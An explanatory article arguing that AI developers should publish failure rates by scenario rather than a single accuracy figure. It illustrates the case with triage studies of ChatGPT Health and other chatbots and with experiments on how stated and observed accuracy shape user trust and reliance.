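# How reporting AI failures by scenario affects users' trust

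## Average accuracy, failure by scenario, and trust

Reporting AI failures by scenario means publishing a separate failure rate for each type of situation in which people use a system, rather than the usual single figure for overall accuracy. A scenario is any type of situation or request that someone can describe in advance, such as a medical emergency or a very short text. The practice matters most when a system works well nearly all the time but performs badly in a rare situation where mistakes have serious consequences. Users who rely on the overall figure may then trust the system in that situation when they should not.

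A single accuracy figure makes it easy to rank systems and gives engineers a clear target. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) acknowledges these advantages, but points out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over several steps) that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The difference matters a great deal to users, because they can avoid tasks on which a system predictably fails but cannot protect themselves from random failures in this way. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that aggregate metrics limit people's understanding of systems already used in driving and medical diagnosis, where a failure can be devastating.

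### The arithmetic of an average

Aggregate accuracy, the share of all tested cases that a system gets right, is a weighted average. Suppose that all requests to a system fall into *n* scenarios. Write *p* for a scenario's share of use and *f* for its failure rate, meaning the share of cases within that scenario that the system gets wrong. Then:

overall failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

Aggregate accuracy is one minus this sum. Nothing in the formula reflects how much a failure costs. To get the expected harm per request, each term needs a further factor *c*, the cost of one failure in that scenario:

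expected harm = p₁f₁c₁ + p₂f₂c₂ + … + pₙfₙcₙ

An imaginary health assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, receives 10,000 requests. Most are routine, but one in a hundred comes from someone with an emergency. The developer then releases an update.

| Scenario | Requests | Failures before the update | Failures after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,900 | 149 (1.5%) | 99 (1.0%) |
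| Emergency | 100 | 50 (50%) | 60 (60%) |
| All | 10,000 | 199 (2.0%) | 159 (1.6%) |
| Aggregate accuracy | | 98.0% | 98.4% |

The developer could truthfully announce that accuracy has gone up, even though people with emergencies now get worse advice. Suppose a routine failure causes one unit of harm and a failure in an emergency causes 1,000. Before the update, the 10,000 requests produce 149 units of routine harm and 50,000 units of emergency harm, so emergencies account for about 99.7% of the total. After the update, there are about a fifth fewer failures, but total harm rises by about a fifth, from 50,149 units to 60,099.

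The ratio of 1,000 is an assumption, but the update increases harm whenever an emergency failure does more than five times as much harm as a routine one, because it removes 50 routine failures and adds 10 emergency failures. A high average can also hide an emergency failure rate well above 50%. An assistant that failed in every emergency and never failed elsewhere would score 99.0%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* explains that certification in fields with a longer history of dangerous machinery puts explicit numbers on rare severe failures and their consequences, instead of relying on an average.

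The average also depends on the mix of requests. If a hospital adopts the original assistant and one request in ten is an emergency, accuracy drops from 98.0% to about 93.6%, although the assistant has not changed. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, note that published figures generally call for caution because a developer's test data may look very different from the cases a model handles in use. Per-scenario failure rates are more likely to hold in a new setting, provided that the hospital's emergencies resemble those in the test. A hospital that knows its own mix can then use these rates to calculate its own average.

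The first of two practical difficulties in measuring those rates is sample size. If a developer tests on 1,000 requests drawn at random from real use, only about ten will be emergencies. With a true failure rate of 50%, ten emergencies will produce between two and eight failures about 98% of the time, so the measured rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%. To get a usable rate for a rare scenario, a developer has to collect cases of it specifically.

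The other difficulty is choosing the scenarios, since the formulas hold for any division of the requests, even an unhelpful one. If the developer files emergencies under "questions about symptoms" with thousands of questions about colds, the accuracy for that category is an average that can hide failures in emergencies. Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification, after *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019), which found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) treats the problem mathematically, judging a model on its error within each subgroup as well as over the whole population. It notes that the subgroups that matter may be unknown, so approximating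 them may require a very large family of candidate groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observed that the failures clinicians care about do not always match the labels developers already have.

### Trust and reliance, and how researchers measure them

In *Trust in Automation*, a review that research about AI still draws on heavily, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, specifically a person's expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help them reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which here means what the person does with the system's output. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour within the constraints the person faces.

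Because of those constraints, trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator who trusts a system may have no time to switch it on, or may decide that using it isn't worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, mention the opposite case, in which someone has a low opinion of a system but has to rely on it anyway. A parent with a sick child at night and no doctor available might be in that position.

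Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability in the situation at hand warrants, while over-reliance means following its output when it is wrong. Either can occur without the other. A person can overtrust the health assistant in emergencies for years without ever over-relying on it in one, because no emergency comes up. Someone whose trust is exactly right for routine questions will still follow a wrong answer about 15 times in 1,000.

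Researchers usually measure trust by asking for a rating. Yin and colleagues had participants say how much they trusted a model's predictions on a scale from 1 ("I didn't trust it at all") to 10 ("I fully trust it"). To measure reliance they counted. Each participant first made a prediction, then saw the model's prediction, and then had the chance to revise. From this the researchers computed two quantities:

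- The agreement fraction is the number of tasks on which the participant's final answer matches the model's, divided by the number of all tasks.
- The switch fraction takes only the tasks on which the participant at first disagreed with the model, and gives the share of them on which the participant changed to the model's answer.

Suppose a participant does 20 tasks, initially disagrees with the model on 8, switches to its answer on 4 of those, and keeps every other answer. The agreement fraction is 16 of 20, or 80%, and the switch fraction is 4 of 8, or 50%. The switch fraction is the better measure of the model's influence, because 12 of the 16 agreements would have happened without the model.

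Neither number depends on whether the model was right, so neither can show over-reliance. Researchers need tasks with known answers to measure that, and even then they use different measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Ten used relative AI reliance, which is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Nine used relative self-reliance, which is how often people kept their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong.

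Definitions of over-reliance vary even within that review. Its text describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in its appendix counts only cases where the AI led a participant to change a correct first answer to an incorrect one. The formula therefore misses cases where the AI confirms a person's mistake, which are important in emergencies. For example, it would not count a man having a heart attack who assumes that his jaw pain is a dental problem and whose chatbot agrees.

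Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the standard definition, which calls reliance inappropriate whenever the AI turns out to be wrong, confuses bad decisions with bad luck. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, and compare this with the level of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. They then measure how far the person's payoff falls short of the rational decision-maker's, so that mistakes with larger consequences count for more. They divide this shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

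A person who follows the health assistant 99% of the time may have the rate about right and still lose a great deal if the 1% of answers they reject are scattered among routine questions instead of being the answers about emergencies. A breakdown by scenario is meant to reduce this discrimination loss.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that well-matched trust and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how many AI predictions people follow. Yin and colleagues, for example, treat their two fractions as measures of trust. When a study reports that "trust" went up, it helps to check whether participants gave a higher rating or changed what they did. The samples are also limited, since the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The measures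 mostly suit tasks with one right answer that a person accepts or rejects, so they are a poor fit for chatbot advice, which may be half right.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See were mainly interested in what makes trust appropriate, since trusting automation too much or too little can do damage. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automation too little and rejected controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust matches a system's capability.

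Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is called overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is called distrust.

Resolution is how finely trust changes as capability changes. If users would rate their trust in the health assistant 8 out of 10 whether it failed on 2% or 20% of requests, their trust has poor resolution, and publishing a more accurate figure for its failure rate would make little difference to them.

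Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part or state of the system. Lee and See divide it into functional and temporal specificity. Functional specificity is how far a person's trust reflects the capability of each function or mode rather than the system as a whole. A person whose trust has high temporal specificity adjusts it over time, including when a change in context affects what the system can do.

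A user's trust can be well calibrated overall and still have no specificity. Suppose someone has read that the health assistant is 98% accurate and expects every answer, on any subject, to have a 98% chance of being right. (Trust is an attitude, not a probability, but the simplification does no harm here.) The assistant is right 98.5% of the time on routine questions, so they trust it slightly too little there. It is right 50% of the time in emergencies, so they trust it far too much there. Over the original 10,000 requests, they expect about 48 fewer correct routine answers than they will get, and about 48 more correct emergency answers. These errors cancel, so their trust is right on average even though it is wrong in every scenario.

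A single overall rating can hide a user's misplaced trust in particular scenarios, so a study has to measure trust or reliance separately in each one. Lee and See anticipated both this problem and its remedy. They wrote that a high degree of functional specificity, meaning trust that differs across a system's parts or functions, may require specific information at each level of detail. Later work on AI also uses their three properties of trust (calibration, resolution and specificity). One example is *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review of research on coding assistants.

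### The argument for reporting by scenario

The case for publishing failure rates by scenario runs in four steps, and a failure at any one of them would undo it.

Average accuracy can hide rare but harmful failures. Only measurement can show whether a given system performs poorly in some scenario, how poorly it performs, and how much harm a failure there causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reliability problems as especially important to track in settings such as medicine, because use is growing quickly and failures there can cause severe harm.

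Second, reported accuracy affects users' trust, so a misleading average can mislead them. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) counts performance metrics and model documentation among the "trustworthiness cues" people use to form a judgement, and Yin and colleagues found in experiments that a model's stated accuracy affects how far people follow it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* blames the focus on aggregate scores for unwarranted trust in deployed systems. It proposes that evaluators release a model's response to every test item, and it offers an archive of 10 million such responses to show that this is feasible. Such an archive would let researchers find the scenarios where a model does badly, but most users would never open it, and it would not by itself show what users believe.

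To use a breakdown of failures by scenario, people have to read it, remember it and recognise which scenario they are in. Recognising the scenario may be the hardest step, since a person with an emergency does not always know that they have one. Lee and See warn that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust, because people must also be able to take it in. But they also cite research on organisations which found that trust in a supervisor and trust in the organisation are distinct and depend on different things, so it would not be strange for people to trust a part and a whole to different degrees.

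Reporting failures by scenario could greatly reduce harm. Suppose that users of the original health assistant could instead ring a nurse, who gives wrong advice one time in ten whatever the question. Users who knew only the assistant's 98.0% average accuracy would never ring, but those who saw its failures by scenario would ring in emergencies and use the assistant for routine questions. Emergency failures would then fall from 50 to 10. Total failures would fall to 159, the same as after the developer's update, so accuracy would also be the same, at 98.4%. But the harm would be 10,149 units, compared with 60,099 after the update.

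Fourth, using the breakdown lowers overtrust without causing needless distrust. A user who learns that the assistant fails in half of all emergencies might reasonably wonder what else is wrong with it and stop using it for routine questions too. If everyone took every question to the nurse, emergency failures would fall from 50 to 10, but routine failures would rise from 149 to 990. Users would be better off only if an emergency failure were more than about 21 times as bad as a routine one. If it were 1,000 times as bad, they clearly would be, and a little needless distrust would do little harm by comparison. If it were ten times as bad, they would be worse off than if they had never seen the breakdown.

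## Medical advice from chatbots and the emergencies an average can hide

Researchers had found averages hiding serious failures well before people began asking chatbots for medical advice. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems' overall error rates were about 6% to 12%, but their error rates were at most 1% for lighter-skinned men and about 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women. All three companies then released new versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three systems' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by roughly 18 to 30 percentage points. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, got more than a fifth of darker-skinned women wrong. Publishing failures by subgroup may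 therefore push developers to fix them, even if users never read the figures.

A 2020 paper on hidden stratification in medical imaging tested a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87 overall on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of sick patients above healthy ones. It scored 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats a collapsed lung, but only 0.77 on patients without one. The overall score hid the model's poor performance on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. Later methods search for such subgroups automatically. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), for example, groups cases by how a model represents them internally.

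### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, researchers mostly based at Mount Sinai in New York were testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used 60 vignettes, or short written descriptions of imaginary patients. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs.

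The researchers ran each vignette 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient mentioned a misleading opinion, such as a friend's view that the problem was nothing serious. This produced 960 responses, each from a new conversation. In each prompt, they asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

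To set the reference standard, three physicians on the research team independently assigned levels using clinical guidelines and their own judgement, and they agreed closely. They gave half of the vignettes a single correct level and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not give an overall accuracy figure, but their counts work out to 66% accuracy on the vignettes with a single correct level.

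| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 45 (35.2%) | 83, all too urgent |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 119 (93.0%) | 9 |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 123 (76.9%) | 37 |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 31 (48.4%) | 33, all not urgent enough |
| All | 480 | 318 (66.3%) | 162 |

The chatbot did worst on the least and most urgent cases, where its mistakes have very different consequences. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it told 64.8% to seek care, mostly by booking a routine appointment, and sent none to an emergency department. It told 51.6% of the emergency patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This second error, called under-triage, can delay lifesaving treatment.

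A score of 66% would not reassure many people. But the chatbot answered 96.0% of the vignettes with two acceptable levels acceptably, and including them raises its score over all 960 responses to about 81%. The 33 missed emergencies lower that score by only 3.4 percentage points. If OpenAI had fixed them all, the score would have risen to just under 85%, about the same gain as from fixing 33 recommendations for unnecessary appointments.

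The emergency failure rate is also an average. The four emergency vignettes covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), it under-triaged none of the 128 cases. Pooling all six conditions would lower the failure rate from 52% to 17%. A developer who published either number as the failure rate for "emergencies" would alarm stroke patients needlessly and give asthma patients too little warning.

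The asthma responses give some idea of what went wrong. In one, the chatbot noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told OPB that the chatbot got textbook emergencies right and had trouble where there was an "element of time". Adding test results raised accuracy across the single-level vignettes from 54.6% to 77.9%, but under-triage of emergencies also rose, from 46.9% to 56.2%. The rise in under-triage could be due to chance in a sample of this size, but emergencies did not show the improvement seen in the average.

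Some failures were also hard for users to predict. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and only four ever triggered a banner linking to a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave symptoms alone, and in none when it added normal laboratory results. The researchers argue, citing Lee and See, that users cannot learn when to rely on a system that behaves this inconsistently. A published failure rate of 50% for such patients would be accurate, but they still could not tell from it when the banner would appear.

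### Objections to the test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access to it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They reasoned that patients describe their symptoms less completely than clinicians do, so a chatbot that fails on clear descriptions is unlikely to do better in ordinary use. Nadkarni added in Healthcare Brew that people will use such tools for triage whatever the developer intends. Ruani, an outside researcher, replied in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health 'could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death', expert warns* that a plausible risk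 of harm, even in a simulation, is enough to justify stronger safeguards. These are good reasons to take the failures seriously, but they do not show how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real conversations.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney made a more detailed criticism in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They pointed out that the original prompt forced the chatbot to pick a letter and forbade it to ask questions. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models in four formats. The formats used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's own words, and either required a letter or allowed a free answer, which two language models then converted into a letter.

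| Format | Overall accuracy | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the emergency failure rate depends heavily on the test's format. When the models answered freely, every missed emergency received advice in the 24-to-48-hour category, but that advice was usually to be seen the same day and to go to hospital if some condition was met. For ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. A physician who reviewed a sample of the free answers judged 20 of 23 safe. The physician did not accept that the asthma case had to be an emergency, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses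 in the original study.

This seriously challenges the 52% figure, which rests on four vignettes and partly on a disputed label. But the critics could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. They also withdrew a broader claim from an earlier version of their paper, that letting models converse naturally "rescues" their triage. In their own results, too, the average hid a change in emergency performance. When they removed the answer instructions from the original prompt, overall accuracy barely changed, but under-triage of emergencies about doubled.

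### Later models and the choice of a threshold

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, offer a different explanation for the missed emergencies. Triage depends on how likely an emergency is, and also on how bad it would be to miss one compared with sending someone to hospital needlessly. If a missed emergency costs *m* and a needless referral costs *r*, a system that minimises expected cost should refer a patient whenever

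probability of an emergency > r / (r + m)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the system should refer anyone with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of having an emergency. The threshold rises to 10/11 (about 91%) if a needless referral is ten times as bad as a missed emergency. Two systems with the same medical knowledge can therefore give the same patient opposite advice because they weigh the two errors differently.

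The researchers asked several models for the probability that each patient in the Mount Sinai vignettes needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. The models' probabilities scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the X-ray model, so all of them were good at telling which patients were more likely to have an emergency. In its published responses, ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital needlessly. None of those patients could have stayed at home, but some could have waited a day or two to see a doctor. The other models, which included GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and referred 12% to 28% of the other patients needlessly.

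An average can rank a system that misses about half of all emergencies above one that misses none. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have an emergency, and each answer is scored only on whether it correctly sends the user to an emergency department or keeps them away. ChatGPT Health would miss 52 emergencies and make 990 needless referrals, so its accuracy would be 89.6%. A model with the best results in both ranges would miss no emergencies but make 1,188 needless referrals, so its accuracy would be 88.1%.

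Yamin and colleagues could also move the threshold by telling a model how to weigh the two errors. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without more needless referrals. But ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of needless referrals, so the choice of threshold cannot explain all of its missed emergencies.

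Nobody can now repeat the original test, because the version of ChatGPT Health that Mount Sinai tested is no longer publicly accessible. In June 2026, OpenAI claimed that its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). The following month it announced a space for medical records inside ChatGPT, according to CBS News. Comparable results on those tests would not by themselves show how often the free model misses an emergency.

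In independent tests, newer models miss fewer cases, but they still miss high-risk cases more often than cases overall. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases and 8% of high-risk ones. The figures were 9.3% and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 22% for Grok 4.1. High-risk cases made up a third of the test but are probably much rarer in everyday use, so the overall rates there would be lower.

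### What happens when members of the public use chatbots

All of these tests gave the chatbot a complete description of the patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, instead studied people using chatbots. Each of the 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, imagined having the symptoms in a scenario, listed the conditions they thought relevant, and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was an internet search or a trusted website.

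When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure. Participants in all groups tended to underestimate the urgency of their condition.

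Part of the trouble was that participants left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that this happened in the first message of 16. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. This partly supports OpenAI's point about follow-up questions, since a chatbot can ask for missing details during a conversation. But small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

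The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024. Current models are considerably better, but it is less certain that their users also do better. In the same study, neither high scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well people did with a model.

### Recognising an emergency

These results are relevant to the earlier point that a breakdown by scenario protects only users who can tell which scenario they are in. Suppose an AI fails in 50 of 100 emergencies, and patients recognise 60 of the 100 as possible emergencies. Every patient has read about the failure rate, and those who recognise an emergency go straight to hospital. If the AI's failures are independent of the patients' recognition, the 100 emergencies divide as follows.

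| | AI would fail | AI would be right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient recognises the emergency | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Patient does not recognise it | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The warning prevents 30 failures but not the other 20, in which the patient had no reason to apply it. In general, if the AI fails in a share *f* of emergencies and patients recognise a share *q*, a share *f*(1 − *q*) of all emergencies still ends in failure, however clearly the developer publishes the rate.

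Independence means that the AI fails equally often in the emergencies patients recognise and in those they miss. This assumption may be too optimistic, because the same features can mislead both the AI and the patient. ChatGPT Health made no mistakes on stroke or anaphylaxis, which many people would recognise. It did badly on an asthma attack in which the patient could still talk normally, and a patient might well find that reassuring too.

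Chatbots also depend on what patients tell them. Someone who doesn't realise that a symptom is serious may not mention it, which makes the chatbot more likely to miss the emergency too. False reassurance from other people could mislead both the patient and the chatbot. In the Mount Sinai vignettes where two levels were acceptable, the chatbot changed its advice in 13.3% of responses when friends or family made misleading remarks, compared with 3.3% without them. About half of all the changes that the researchers recorded were towards less urgent care.

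If the AI failed in 30 of the 40 emergencies that patients miss and 20 of the 60 that they recognise, its published failure rate would still be 50%, but the warning would prevent 20 failures instead of 30. In the worst case, the AI would fail in all 40 missed emergencies, and the warning would prevent only 10 failures.

A chatbot could also recognise emergencies that patients would miss. ChatGPT Health sent every patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department when the vignette gave only symptoms, although a layperson might not think that thirst and nausea were an emergency. None of these studies measured how often the chatbot fails the same patients who don't recognise an emergency themselves.

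The chatbot's manner is unlikely to help patients recognise the danger. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time. One of Bean and colleagues' participants justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Fraile Navarro and colleagues observed chatbots giving conditional advice, such as going to hospital if a reading is high. This can help a patient who has a meter and uses it, but the patient must still decide whether the condition has been met.

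Developers could make scenarios easier for patients to identify by describing them in terms of what patients can observe. A warning about "emergencies" requires patients to make the judgement they came to the chatbot for, whereas they can notice for themselves when an inhaler has not helped an asthma attack. A warning about such attacks would have covered 28 of the 33 emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed, but OpenAI could have written it only if it had tested asthma separately.

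## One overall accuracy figure and how far people follow it

A single accuracy figure can mislead people about emergencies only if it affects what they do. Experiments suggest it does, but the effect is modest and shrinks once people have seen how well the system performs.

Researchers distinguish a system's stated accuracy from its observed accuracy. Stated accuracy is the figure that users receive before they start, usually from a developer's own tests. Observed accuracy is how often the system is right while they use it. Yin and colleagues ran three large experiments on how each affects people's reliance on a model.

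### Predicting the outcomes of speed dates

In the first experiment, 1,994 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, predicted whether one of the daters on each of 40 real speed dates wanted to see the other again. Participants first read about that dater, including what the person looked for in a partner and how they rated the other dater on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity. After making a prediction, participants saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer.

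The researchers randomly divided participants into groups. They told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy, and told the others that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier set of speed daters. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models, one with each accuracy, that made the same predictions on the 40 dates in the study. Everyone saw identical predictions, so any difference between these groups had to come from the stated figure. After 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. Then they moved on to the other 20 dates.

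Yin and colleagues measured reliance by the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, which counts only the dates on which a participant at first disagreed with the model. They reported the effect of the stated accuracy on these measures, and on self-reported trust, as eta squared (η²), the share of the variation between participants that the stated accuracy accounts for. η² ranges from 0, if the stated accuracy made no difference, to 1, if it explained all the differences between participants.

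| Measure | η² before feedback | η² after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

Before the feedback, the stated figure accounted for about 4% of the variation in agreement and 6% of the variation in switching. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, describe the same results as participants agreeing with the model on about 75% of dates if they had read a low figure or none, and on about 80% if they had read a high one. After the feedback, the effect was still detectable but less than a quarter as large.

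Before the feedback, participants who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure, but there was little sign of a difference within either group. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution, meaning that it did not closely track differences in accuracy. If users respond to figures for single scenarios in the same way, disclosing that accuracy falls from 95% to 70% in some scenario might change how much they follow the model, but disclosing a fall from 70% to 60% might not.

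People who had read nothing behaved much like people who had read a low figure. Publishing a high average therefore leads people to follow the system more than they would if the developer had published no figure.

To check that participants were taking the task seriously, the researchers offered some of them 10 cents for each correct final answer, on top of the $1.50 everyone received. The bonus had no detectable effect on how far they followed the model, before or after the feedback. But it was tiny, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the result might not hold for doctors making life-or-death decisions. Every mistake also had the same consequence, which is rarely true in medicine.

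### After people see the model perform

An observed accuracy of 80% is fairly high, so Yin and colleagues next tested more extreme results. In their second experiment, 757 people read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate, and then learned that it had been right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. When the model had been right every time, people who had read 90% still followed it more than people who had read 60%. When it had been right only 55% of the time, the researchers detected no difference between the two groups.

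The researchers thought that the gap between 60% and 90% might have been too small for an experiment of this size to detect the effect. Their third experiment, with 1,042 people, supports this explanation. It used stated figures of 50% and 90%, and this time the stated figure still mattered after people had seen the model score 55%. A poor record probably weakens the influence of a high stated figure without removing it.

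The third experiment mainly tested the effect of observed accuracy. The model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right, then made the same predictions for everyone on the last 20. People followed it more if it had been more accurate on the first 20, whatever stated accuracy they had read.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and gave each prediction a confidence score, the model's estimate of its chance of being right. Some participants saw only scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and others only scores between 0.8 and 1. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the observed accuracy on the first 20 dates was 55% or 95%.

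Before the feedback, raising the stated accuracy by 30 percentage points increased agreement by 2.9 points and switching by 5.5 points among people who saw the weaker model. The table gives the effects after the feedback as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

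| Measure | Stated accuracy (90% against 60%) | Observed accuracy (95% against 55%) | Confidence (high against low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.15 | 0.35 | No clear effect |
| Switch fraction | 0.19 | 0.75 | No clear effect |
| Self-reported trust | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 | No clear effect |
| Belief that predictions were correct | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Participants thought that a confident model was more likely to be right, but they didn't follow it reliably more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. Since each participant saw only a narrow range of scores, the experiment provides little evidence about whether confidence scores can help people spot individual wrong answers.

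The accuracy people observed influenced them much more than the stated accuracy, even though 20 dates are a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time has about a 98% chance of scoring from 60% to 95% on 20 tasks. Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly lose trust in an accurate model that starts badly.

For rare failures, the opposite mistake is more worrying. Someone who asks the imaginary health assistant 20 routine questions has about a 74% chance of getting 20 correct answers, because it fails on only 1.5% of such questions. If they have also read that it is 98% accurate, those answers seem to confirm the figure. Rechkemmer and Yin found that, after the feedback, a higher stated accuracy made people switch to the model's answers more often only if its observed accuracy was also high. So a good record on routine questions may keep people influenced by the average, although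 neither indicates that the assistant fails in half of all emergencies.

This is an inference, because neither study varied the model's reliability from one type of case to another, so neither can show whether someone who has read a high overall figure would follow a chatbot as readily on chest pain as on a cold. The models in these experiments also gave yes-or-no answers to a single type of question, and the effects may differ in size for language models, which give longer answers on almost any subject. Participants received an exact score for the model halfway through. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) points out that real users rarely get such feedback immediately, if at all, so stated accuracy may keep more of its influence outside the laboratory.

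### How people rate their own judgement

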